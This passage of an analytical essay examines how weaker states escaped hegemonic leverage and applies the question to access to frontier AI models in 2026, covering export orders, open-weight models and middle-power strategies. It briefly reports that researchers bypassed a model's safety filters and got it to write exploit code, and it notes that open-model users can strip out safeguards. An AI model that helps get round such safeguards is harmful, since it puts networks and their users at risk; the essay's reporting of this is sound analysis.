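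India had no comparable monopoly, but it could buy oil from many countries, and American drivers would also pay more if it stopped buying from Russia during a shortage. Washington also wanted India as a partner, and Trump cited a new ten-year defence framework when he lifted the tariff. A small country that bought Russian oil would have had less effect on the world price and less to offer the Pentagon.

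Some would say that both countries merely rearranged their dependence without escaping American leverage, and China's AI industry gives this view good support. Researchers found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* (2026). Even some of Huawei's Ascend processors contained silicon that TSMC had made for an intermediary.

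India swapped some of its dependence on the Gulf for dependence on Russia, which supplied 35% of its crude in November, according to TASS's *Oil supplies from Russia to India reach 1.75 mln barrels per day* (2026). Its record purchases also relied on American waivers. But India moved back towards Iraq and Saudi Arabia within months, once their oil became cheaper. On Lovett's account, a buyer with such a low exit cost for each supplier is less dominated, even though it will always need oil from one of them.

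The argument is harder to dismiss for China. Chinese companies could do without the 600,000 H200s their government refused to admit partly because they were renting or smuggling better chips, so the refusal shows less independence than it seems to. If Washington enforces the November rules strictly, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on what Huawei and SMIC can make.

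## Why American dominance was accepted: exit, restraint, benefit or lack of choice

Most governments since 1945 have gone along with American power most of the time, although China and India fought back against American pressure. According to the counter-reply, governments went along because they could resist or leave. Other writers think they did so because the United States limited itself, because they gained from the arrangement, or because they had no real alternative. Several of these explanations can be true at once, even of the same country, but they lead to different predictions about which states will leave, stay or complain.

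### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, but if the unhappiest members do leave, managers may hear fewer complaints. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) extended the idea to emigration, which both Ireland and East Germany came to see as a threat to their existence.

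Applying this to a hegemon requires a further step, because the members are now states. A state can quit an alliance, but it cannot move away from its neighbours and may still need the hegemon's markets.

If the option to leave explains why states accepted American power, Washington should have tried harder to satisfy states that could leave, and threats to leave should have produced results. Iceland fits this explanation well. In 1976 it threatened to close the American base at Keflavík, though it never did, and Washington pressed Britain to settle with Iceland. France lost influence by leaving. Within two years of its withdrawal from NATO's command, the remaining members adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces first, which France had blocked before it withdrew.

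In *Exit from hegemony*, Cooley and Nexon (2020) write about leaving a whole international order, which is broader than leaving an alliance. They think three groups are now abandoning the American order. Russia and China contest its norms and build their own regional institutions, weaker states turn to new patrons, and right-wing nationalist movements undermine support for it, including in the United States.

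The important change for weaker states is the end of what *Exit from hegemony* calls the "patronage monopoly", the period when the United States and its allies faced little competition as providers of economic and military help. The newer patrons do not insist on liberal policies in return. Pakistan came up against the monopoly in 1998, when even the Islamic Development Bank wanted it to settle with Washington first.

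The exit explanation fits the 1990s poorly. Weaker states had fewer alternatives to American patronage than at any time since 1945. If having alternatives made American power acceptable, governments should have become warier of it, but several asked to join NATO, and Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic entered in 1999. The treaty's clause allowing any member to leave on a year's notice may have reassured them, but fear of Russia seems a more likely motive.

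### A hegemon that bound itself by rules

In the political scientist John Ikenberry's account, a state that has just won a great war can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will support. The weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so promises alone will not reassure them. The winner therefore joins institutions that limit how it can use its power and make it harder for it to leave.

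Ikenberry argues in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that American alliances survived the Soviet collapse because institutions bind their members. Neorealists, who think states form alliances mainly to balance against other powers, had expected the alliances to weaken. Ikenberry thinks they overlooked this binding effect.

His account also includes gains for the weaker states. *Crisis of the Old Order* describes bargains in which the United States provided security, stability and open markets as "services". West Germany and Japan, once defeated enemies, became strategic partners and two of the world's three largest economies. His explanation differs from one based only on benefits because he claims that the United States also bound itself.

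If he is right, the United States should have kept to its rules even when they were inconvenient, and allies it treated considerately should have been more loyal than those it coerced. Britain and France show the opposite pattern. Washington forced Britain to withdraw from Suez, and Britain then moved closer to the United States. Washington treated France fairly gently before 1966, at least over the alliance, but France left NATO's integrated military command anyway.

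The rules did not protect Guatemala either. In 1951 the United States ratified the charter of the Organization of American States, which forbade any state to intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, for any reason. Three years later it organised the coup against Árbenz. A defender of Ikenberry could reasonably reply that his argument is mainly about the industrial democracies, but then restraint explains acceptance by only some of the countries under American power.

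Better evidence comes from American domestic politics. India's supporters lobbied Congress to lift the 1998 sanctions, and in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs. A foreign government that cannot overpower the United States may still find Americans willing to argue its case. In Hirschman's terms, India had some voice in Washington even though it belonged to no alliance it could threaten to leave.

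### Invitations and protection

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called American power in Western Europe after 1945 an "empire by invitation". European governments asked for American money, a treaty and eventually troops, often before Washington had decided to provide them. On this view, they accepted American leadership because they thought they would be worse off without it.

The political scientist David Lake turned a similar idea into a theory of authority. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) describes a bargain in which the citizens of a weaker state accept a dominant state's authority in return for order. He thinks relations between states range from nearly equal to strongly hierarchical, with security and economic relations varying separately.

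If weaker states receive protection in this bargain, they should need to spend less on their own defence. Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* compared many countries and found that those in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence relative to the size of their economies, and he concludes that "subordination pays". The finding is suggestive, but some of the weaker states had not freely chosen to spend less. Japan, for example, adopted a constitution renouncing war while under American occupation. France also complicates the bargain, because it left NATO's command but kept most of the protection, and its defence spending fell as a share of national income over the following decade.

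If states accepted American dominance because they benefited from it, they should have stayed while they needed protection and left when they needed it less. This explanation fits more of the cases than exit or restraint does. France left NATO's command when it thought the threat to Europe had declined. New Zealand had no enemy nearby. Britain moved closer to Washington after Suez and got nuclear weapons technology in return. West Germany, which had the most to fear from a Soviet attack, stayed.

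Almost any acceptance of dominance can be described as a benefit. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster for protection is better off than one who refuses, because the gangster punishes refusal. Guatemalan officers who abandoned Árbenz probably gained too, if the alternative was fighting American troops. A benefit supports the tolerability argument only if it exceeds what the state would have had if the hegemon had left it alone, and nobody can observe that directly.

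An invitation also comes from whoever is in government, and many citizens may oppose it. In the French election of 1951, the Communist Party, which opposed the American alliance, won about a quarter of the vote.

### States that had no choice

Postcolonial critics deny that most of the world found American dominance tolerable. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, argued in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965) that a state could be formally independent while outsiders directed its economy and thereby its politics. Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) shows that he and other anticolonial leaders thought formal independence was not enough, and tried to change international rules so that strong states could no longer dominate weak ones.

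Republican philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Ronzoni and Laborde, in *What is a Free State?*, argue that globalisation creates unchecked power that lets other states and private organisations dominate a state. A poor country that escapes one hegemon may therefore still be exposed to its lenders. Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016) adds that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if their government does not represent them. Acceptance by Castillo Armas, whom the Americans had helped into office, therefore does not show that Guatemala accepted American power after 1954.

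If lack of choice explains acceptance, weak states should object only when they risk little by doing so. Something like this happened in the 1970s. In May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on a "New International Economic Order", which asserted the right to nationalise foreign companies and called for fairer prices for raw materials. The United States and other rich countries objected to parts of it, and little of it took effect. Most of the world's governments were clearly dissatisfied with the economic order. A review of *Exit from Hegemony* notes that most states adopted liberal principles "willingly or unwillingly", which is accurate but doesn't settle whether they did so for lack of choice.

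Contented governments are hard to tell from frightened ones while the pressure on them lasts. The end of the Cold War offers a partial test. Once Moscow made clear in 1989 that it would not use force to save communist governments, the Warsaw Pact fell apart within two years. NATO lost its main enemy at about the same time, and none of its members left. This is strong evidence that Western European countries had not stayed in NATO for lack of choice.

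It says less about Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Philippines, a former American colony, had hosted large American bases for decades. In 1991 its Senate voted 12 to 11 to reject a new treaty for the naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the next year. Some Filipinos evidently found the arrangement intolerable, but Washington let the country end it.

### Was being able to leave necessary?

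The ability to leave was neither necessary nor sufficient for states to accept American dominance. West Germany could not have sent the Americans home during the Cold War without great danger, yet its governments supported the alliance. That is a strong counterexample to the suggestion, often made, that American power was tolerable only because states could leave. France could leave, and it still refused to accept the integrated command.

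One ally's freedom to leave could still have helped the others. Customers who compare prices can keep a shop's prices low for customers who don't, as long as the shop charges everyone the same. Likewise, if Washington applied common rules to all its allies because some might leave, West Germany benefited from France's freedom to do so. This protection is fragile because a hegemon that can deal with each ally separately need not offer them all the same terms. In the 1980s Washington cut off much of its alliance cooperation with New Zealand but left its ties with Australia intact.

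Being able to leave also let governments change terms they disliked without rejecting the whole arrangement. France left NATO's military command but never withdrew from the treaty. The evidence supports a modest version of the counter-reply, that the chance to resist or leave made American power more tolerable for some states. Protection better explains why Western Europe as a whole accepted it.

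### Leaving by permission

Republican political theorists have a more basic objection, that a state which left only because the hegemon allowed it was never free to leave. Similarly, a master may let a servant go whenever she asks, but if he could refuse, her freedom to leave still depends on his goodwill.

In *Beyond consent and coercion*, Lanoszka (2013) argues that scholars should classify international hierarchies by whether they involve domination, rather than by how much they rely on consent or coercion. A weaker state may consent to an arrangement and still be at the stronger state's mercy. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) wants a world of separate states in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company, a standard that permission to leave does not meet.

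The natural reply is that some states did not need the dominant power's permission to resist or escape its leverage. If it tried to stop a state and failed, the result did not depend on its restraint. Most cases are fairly easy to sort by whether it tried and failed.

| What the stronger state did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tried to prevent it and failed | Yugoslavia's break with Moscow, the French bomb, India's 1998 tests |
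| Held back penalties that might have worked | New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships |
| Gave or withheld permission | India's access to nuclear trade in 2008, France's attempts to buy large American computers, India's record imports of Russian oil in 2026 |
| Prevented or reversed it | Britain at Suez, the land reform in Guatemala, Hungary's revolt |

France's withdrawal from NATO's command is harder to classify, because Johnson chose to be patient and a different president might have retaliated. A president determined to punish France could have made things unpleasant for it, but he would have struggled to bring it back into the command, since he could not stop defending it without exposing West Germany. He could have punished New Zealand with the trade restrictions that Lange feared. France could therefore leave mostly because Washington could not block it, while New Zealand's exit depended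 much more on American restraint.

The weakness in this reply is that what a hegemon can block depends on what it is willing to do. The United States had enough military power to overthrow almost any of these governments. In Hungary, Moscow accepted thousands of deaths and worldwide condemnation to keep an ally, and Washington would not have done the same in France. American leaders may have held back because other allies would have deserted them, which would make those allies a real check on American power, or out of decency, in which case France was safe only as long as that decency lasted. Both motives were probably present, and they are hard to separate in the historical record.

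Wood doubts that states can secure freedom through their own strength, even when nobody can block their exit. India could test its nuclear weapons in 1998, but the United States punished India far more than India could punish the United States. But a country that can act without the hegemon's approval is freer than one that must wait for a licence. Governments care a good deal about that difference, which is lost in a theory that counts both countries as equally unfree.

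### Escape routes in each case

The table lists what each state could draw on: rival patrons, substitutes, counter-leverage, concealment, restraint or divisions on the stronger side, and time before the pressure became unbearable.

| Case | Rival patron | Substitute | Counter-leverage | Concealment | Restraint or divisions on the stronger side | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | None | None it would accept | Weak | Secret invasion plan, no use later | Little until it complied | Weeks |
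| Egypt, 1956 | Soviet Union | None | Canal and Arab oil | None | Washington opposed the invaders | Months |
| France, from 1958 | None | Its own bomb | Location behind West Germany | None | Johnson avoided reprisals | Years |
| Yugoslavia, from 1948 | United States | Western trade | Weak | None | Moscow did not invade | Years |
| Guatemala, 1954 | Arms from Czechoslovakia only | None | None | Arms shipment discovered | None | Nine days after the invasion |
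| Hungary, 1956 | None | None | None | None | Brief hesitation in Moscow | Under two weeks |
| Iceland, 1975–76 | None | None | Keflavík base | None | Washington pressed Britain | Months |
| New Zealand, from 1984 | None | Little need for protection | Weak | None | No American trade penalties | Decades |
| India, 1998 | None | Its own weapons and reserves | Later, as a partner against China | Hid the preparations | Congress eased the sanctions | Months, then years |
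| China, since 2018 | None | Weaker domestic chips | Rare earths | Probably some smuggling | Washington licensed some chips | Years |
| India, 2025–26 | None | Other oil sellers | Effect on oil prices, value as a partner | None | Waivers and a court ruling | Months |

Restraint or divisions on the American side appear in every case where a state defied Washington and got most of what it wanted. This finding is partly circular, because whenever a weak state survives, the stronger one has by definition done less than it could, and people can easily call that restraint afterwards. Substitutes and counter-leverage are more informative, since an observer could have assessed them in advance. In 1975, for example, anyone could see that NATO wanted the base at Keflavík, which gave Iceland leverage.

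India is the only case where concealment clearly mattered, and concealment suits a single act like a nuclear test better than a continuing policy. New Zealand could not have closed its ports in secret. Time seems to have mattered more. Britain, Guatemala and Hungary all faced pressure that worked within weeks, and none had time to build a substitute or find new allies. France spent years withdrawing its forces before it made the final break. But a hegemon tends to use its fastest form of pressure when it can, so a lack of time may also be a sign that the state was vulnerable in other ways.

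Of the states considered here, only Yugoslavia got a large share of what it needed from a rival patron, though Egypt got useful support from one. Great-power rivalry also helped states that no rival was paying. Washington wanted the Keflavík base in Iceland because of Soviet submarines, could not abandon France because of Soviet armies, and made its exception for India largely because of China.

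## Who can refuse access to advanced AI now

Most countries get frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given date, from American companies, so others can refuse them the chips, the cloud computing, the model itself or its later versions. In June 2026 a US government order cut off every foreign user of two leading models on the day it was sent. Countries can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run without permission because the developers publish the parameters. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones.

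### What a supplier can withhold

| What a country needs | Who can refuse it | Under what law or contract | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, by denying licences to Nvidia and other makers | Export controls | Over years, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud computing | The company that runs the data centre, and sometimes its government | The rental contract, and export controls whose reach is disputed | As soon as the company closes the account |
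| A hosted model | The developer or its government | Terms of service, or an export order | Within hours |
| New versions | The developer or its government | The developer's release policy, or an export order | At the next release |

The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 would have exempted 18 allied countries and set quotas for most others, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The rule was also the first American one to control the parameters of the most capable closed models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a grey market and more efficient software have already weakened control over chips, and suggests also controlling access to running models.

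A country that rents computing power abroad doesn't need to import chips, but it depends on the data centre's owner. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%. He warns that technology companies could cut off weaker states on their own initiative, for instance in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

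The limits of the US government's power to refuse access are less clear. The Commerce Department said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In June 2026 Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The November chip rules nevertheless target remote use by Chinese companies.

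A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can still withdraw the model from customers who buy it through another company's cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withdrew two of them in June, customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

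### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had been limiting access to its strongest model since April. Its Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to fix flaws before attackers found them. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners.

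The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic released Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic admitted new members from more than 15 countries | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met its security requirements |
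| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and a few partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign user of either model | Nobody |
| 26 June | The department exempted "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls | From 1 July, the public worldwide (Fable 5) and approved American organisations (Mythos 5) |

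The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Techzine reports that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview.

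The US Commerce Department cited two sources of authority for its order: a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein (2026) considered this authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never used these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

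The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write equivalent code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the order took a model away from American allies because of an ability that China already had.

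Washington lifted this penalty in less than three weeks, much faster than the 1998 sanctions on India. But foreign customers had no say in that decision and usually no contractual remedy, and the department had published no criteria for it. By Lovett's definition, American power over those customers was close to arbitrary, though the lawsuit was a possible check. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

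### Restrictions for safety and restrictions by nationality

A restriction is about safety if careful foreign and American applicants have the same chance of access. Anthropic's original limits on Mythos Preview roughly meet that test, since the company later admitted organisations from more than 15 countries and said it wanted to reach many more. The exemptions of 26 June do not meet it, because only American organisations got Mythos 5 back, and even a foreign electricity company with excellent security still had to wait.

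The order of 12 June is harder to classify. It was worded in terms of nationality, but its apparent motive was a flaw in the safeguards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an analysis calling it a contested safety measure that used the wrong instrument. On this view, Washington used export control because it was the only legal tool available, not to cut Europe off. A column in Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, raises the possibility that the administration was coercing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without ethical limits.

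The US government has also restricted access to protect its own supply. In April the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview. Officials had security concerns, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without limiting the government's own access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A foreign government could face this kind of refusal even if it were on good terms with Washington.

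On 26 June OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' details with the authorities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". In September OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking from Americans and foreigners alike, which makes this a safety restriction.

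There is little public evidence that foreign governments obtained the strongest models for their own use. Britain is the clearest case of early access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Helping to test a model is not the same as being free to use it, and Britain lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June like everyone else. Anthropic did not name the countries that joined Glasswing in June, and described the new members as companies and nonprofits that run infrastructure or maintain widely used software. Some of them supply governments.

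By late November, Anthropic was offering a newer version of Mythos to vetted security teams and life scientists, with no listed nationality requirement, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price was less than a third of Mythos Preview's in April, so cost is unlikely to keep most governments out.

### What open weights solve

Once a country has downloaded a model's parameters, neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch the model off. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June order made downloadable models more attractive to European and Asian customers because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of copies these customers already have and can run on their own computers.

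Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 processors. A government without that hardware has to rent it, and so depends on a cloud company. Open weights therefore remove the control a developer has over a hosted model, but not the control over chips and cloud computing.

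Open models also do not guarantee access to the next version. Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones, and Beijing could stop them from releasing new ones. The Business Standard column cites reports that China's Commerce Ministry has met with technology companies to discuss export bans on their best models.

Washington might also interfere with access to open models. In July 2026, reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open models prompted protests from 179 founders and start-ups, and then from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying officials in favor of limits. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of the models' parameters and own enough hardware to run them. They also acknowledge a serious drawback of open models: users can remove the safeguards, so attackers benefit from the same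 release.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, but this estimate covered only cyber tasks.

AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3 that month, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

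These results probably overstate what a foreign government loses by relying on Kimi K3. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, but ordinary customers cannot do that with Fable 5. Anthropic admits that its filters also block some harmless security work. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a government that cannot get Mythos, the open model may be closer to the best available tool for testing its own networks than the scores suggest.

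A lag of four months can still be a serious disadvantage when models improve quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded on 17.9% of the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, and that Fable 5.2, released less than three months later, succeeded on 41.3%. Few tests show so large a jump, but a country four months behind would have had none of this gain when Fable 5.2 came out.

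Europe has no equivalent of Kimi K3. France's Mistral trains and publishes its own models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places both Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the threshold for a frontier developer, based on the estimated computing power they use. In an index the Center for a New American Security published in April, all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States or China. Mistral's models may still be good enough for much government work, and France can run them under French law.

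### What middle powers are buying and proposing

Countries with some influence over AI but no frontier developer, often called AI middle powers, have mostly responded by spending on computing. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that estimates of AI costs are very uncertain.

| Programme | Spending | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips, with limits on cooperation with China |
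| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | American rules on technology |
| European Union | A target of €200 billion, partly for four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, and electricity at roughly twice the American price |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | American frontier models |

The main objection to domestic computing is that it replaces one foreign dependence with another. About 70% of the national projects in the April index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A data centre in Riyadh protects Saudi Arabia from a cloud company closing its account, but not from a refusal to license the next generation of chips.

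A smaller version of this plan is easier to defend. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open models for its most sensitive work for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such models don't need to be the best in the world to review code and sort security alerts. If Washington repeated the June order, the government would have a worse model, which is much better than having none.

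Several countries could develop a frontier model jointly and share the expense. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre nearly $40 billion, which the larger European economies could afford together. Keeping up would be harder, because the cost of the leading training runs has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a consortium that spent $1 billion on a run would need nearly $6 billion to match the leaders two years later, and its members would have to agree on funding each time. They would also need researchers whom the American companies already pay very well. Copying older models is far cheaper, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

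Woodward and Rogoyski prefer guaranteed access agreements, in which a producer country would promise published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if it broke the agreement. The drawback is mainly political, since the supplier can ask for concessions in return, as Washington did when it made the Emirates limit their cooperation with China. An ally might also doubt the promise. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

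A few middle powers also control things that American AI companies need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Either government could in principle demand access to frontier models in exchange for continued supply. If it cut off supply, it would lose some of its most valuable exports and could provoke retaliation. So far the United States has gained more from ASML's position than the Netherlands has, by keeping the company's best machines out of China. Taiwan would risk more than the Netherlands because it relies on the United States for protection against China.

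## Would the old escape routes survive AI dominance?

Whether the old escape routes would survive depends on how large the AI lead is and how long it lasts. A lead of a few months would leave weaker states most of the options that France and India had. If the lead lasted years and one government decided who could use the best systems, states that controlled something the leader needed would have the most room. If one country could defeat all its rivals combined, the rest would have to rely on its restraint. Nobody has seen either of these larger leads, so judgements about them are inferences from history and theory.

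### Three sizes of lead

| Situation | What the leader has | What other states can get |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | Systems a few months better than anyone else's | Similar systems from several suppliers |
| Restricted lead | Systems years better, and a government that controls who uses them | Older systems, or the best ones on the leader's terms |
| Overwhelming lead | Enough superiority to defeat all rivals acting together | Whatever the leader allows |

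The situation in late 2026 looks most like a narrow lead, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Washington's order of 12 June also shows that a government can restrict access without being years ahead.

An overwhelming lead is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the arguments that AI could produce one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human-level to far beyond it in that time. A narrow lead could then become an overwhelming one before other governments understood what was happening.

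The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", and compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The administration hopes to achieve this dominance partly through technology exports, which make customers dependent on American suppliers but also give them something to study and copy.

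The next table shows whether each of the six escape routes from the historical cases would work against each kind of lead. These judgements are inferences from those cases, not findings from a study.

| Escape route | Narrow lead | Restricted lead | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival patron | Available | Available, but with older systems | None that could protect a client |
| Substitute | Good enough for most purposes | Good enough for some | Only if the leader permits it |
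| Counter-leverage | Strong for a few states | Strong at first, then weaker | Little |
| Concealment | Uncertain | Harder | Very hard |
| Restraint or divisions | Useful | More important, as other routes narrow | The main protection left |
| Time | Probably years | Depends on the pace of AI progress | Too late |

### A rival patron that is also behind

Yugoslavia survived its break with Moscow because the United States could supply much of what the Soviet bloc withheld. Today, the United States and China are the obvious alternatives to each other as suppliers of AI. If the gap between them is narrow, either could supply a country the other had cut off.

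A patron that was years behind could still be useful. Yugoslavia needed loans and trade, and its new suppliers did not have to be the best in the world. A country that lost access to American models could likewise run its tax office on older Chinese ones. But it would struggle to defend its networks against newer systems, because its patron would be vulnerable to them too.

Two leading countries could also close this route by agreeing to keep the best systems to themselves. Sanctions by several states have succeeded more often than sanctions by one, and if the United States and China both refused access, other countries would have no obvious alternative supplier. The two governments might have good safety reasons for refusing, but a country that lost access would still be just as dependent on them.

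### Substitutes and the cost of a three-year delay

India took about three years to develop its PARAM supercomputer. A delay of that length could matter much more in AI.

Researchers sometimes measure an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months. The systems of a country four months behind can then handle tasks half as long as the leader's. A country three years behind has missed nine doublings, so the leader's systems can handle tasks 512 times as long. If the country's own systems could complete one-hour tasks, the leader's could complete tasks of 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a three-year lead would make the leader's computers only about 2.8 times as fast.

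The leader would not necessarily be 512 times as powerful, because task length doesn't measure how many copies of a system a country can run, or how many factories and soldiers it has. People in the lagging country could also divide a long project into short tasks, much as PARAM's engineers divided a calculation among many small processors.

Physical growth would probably be slower too. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, discusses growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Forethought estimated that factories, robots and other physical capital would then double in about a year. At that rate, a three-year delay would leave a country with an eighth of the capital it would otherwise have had. Forethought later added that faster doubling had become more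 plausible, because AI might first greatly improve its own software.

The trend in task length may not hold either. If the doubling time rose to eight months, a three-year delay would be a factor of about 23. If it fell to two months, the factor would be about 262,000. Because the factor depends so heavily on the doubling time, we can use it to explain why delay might hurt, but not to predict by how much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of it are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

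How much a delay hurts also depends on what the AI is used for. A hospital loses nothing when a foreign hospital gets better software, but a network that could withstand last year's attacks may not withstand this year's. Substitutes would therefore protect a country's public services better than its security.

### Copying the leader's models

The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that copying is easier than discovery. Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could pull permanently ahead. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, just the announcement and a graph of how performance rose with computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers. And a government can hardly keep every exported robot or chip away from people who would take it apart to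 copy it.

A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because few people would have secrets to sell and more advanced systems would be harder to hack. This is plausible for theft, but rivals could still copy products on sale. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop selling its best systems, or sell them only to customers it trusted, and lose the revenue.

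Washington might also oppose open models that came too close to the best closed ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment considered a plan under which open models would undercut American companies after about four months. He doubted that Americans would accept it, because trillion-dollar companies rely on selling exclusive models for their revenue.

In every past case of copying, people did the research. Those cases are good evidence of how copying would go if the lead in AI were narrow, but weaker evidence of how it would go if AI did the research and its owner kept the results.

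### Inputs that AI cannot yet replace

China's rare earths helped it win lower American tariffs, and countries that supply scarce inputs for AI might win concessions in the same way. Forethought points out that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. For example, if the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines.

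AI could even make some inputs more valuable. Once AI made mental work abundant, workers, factories and raw materials would be scarce, and most of those are outside the United States. In Forethought's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. If American AI companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the profit. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

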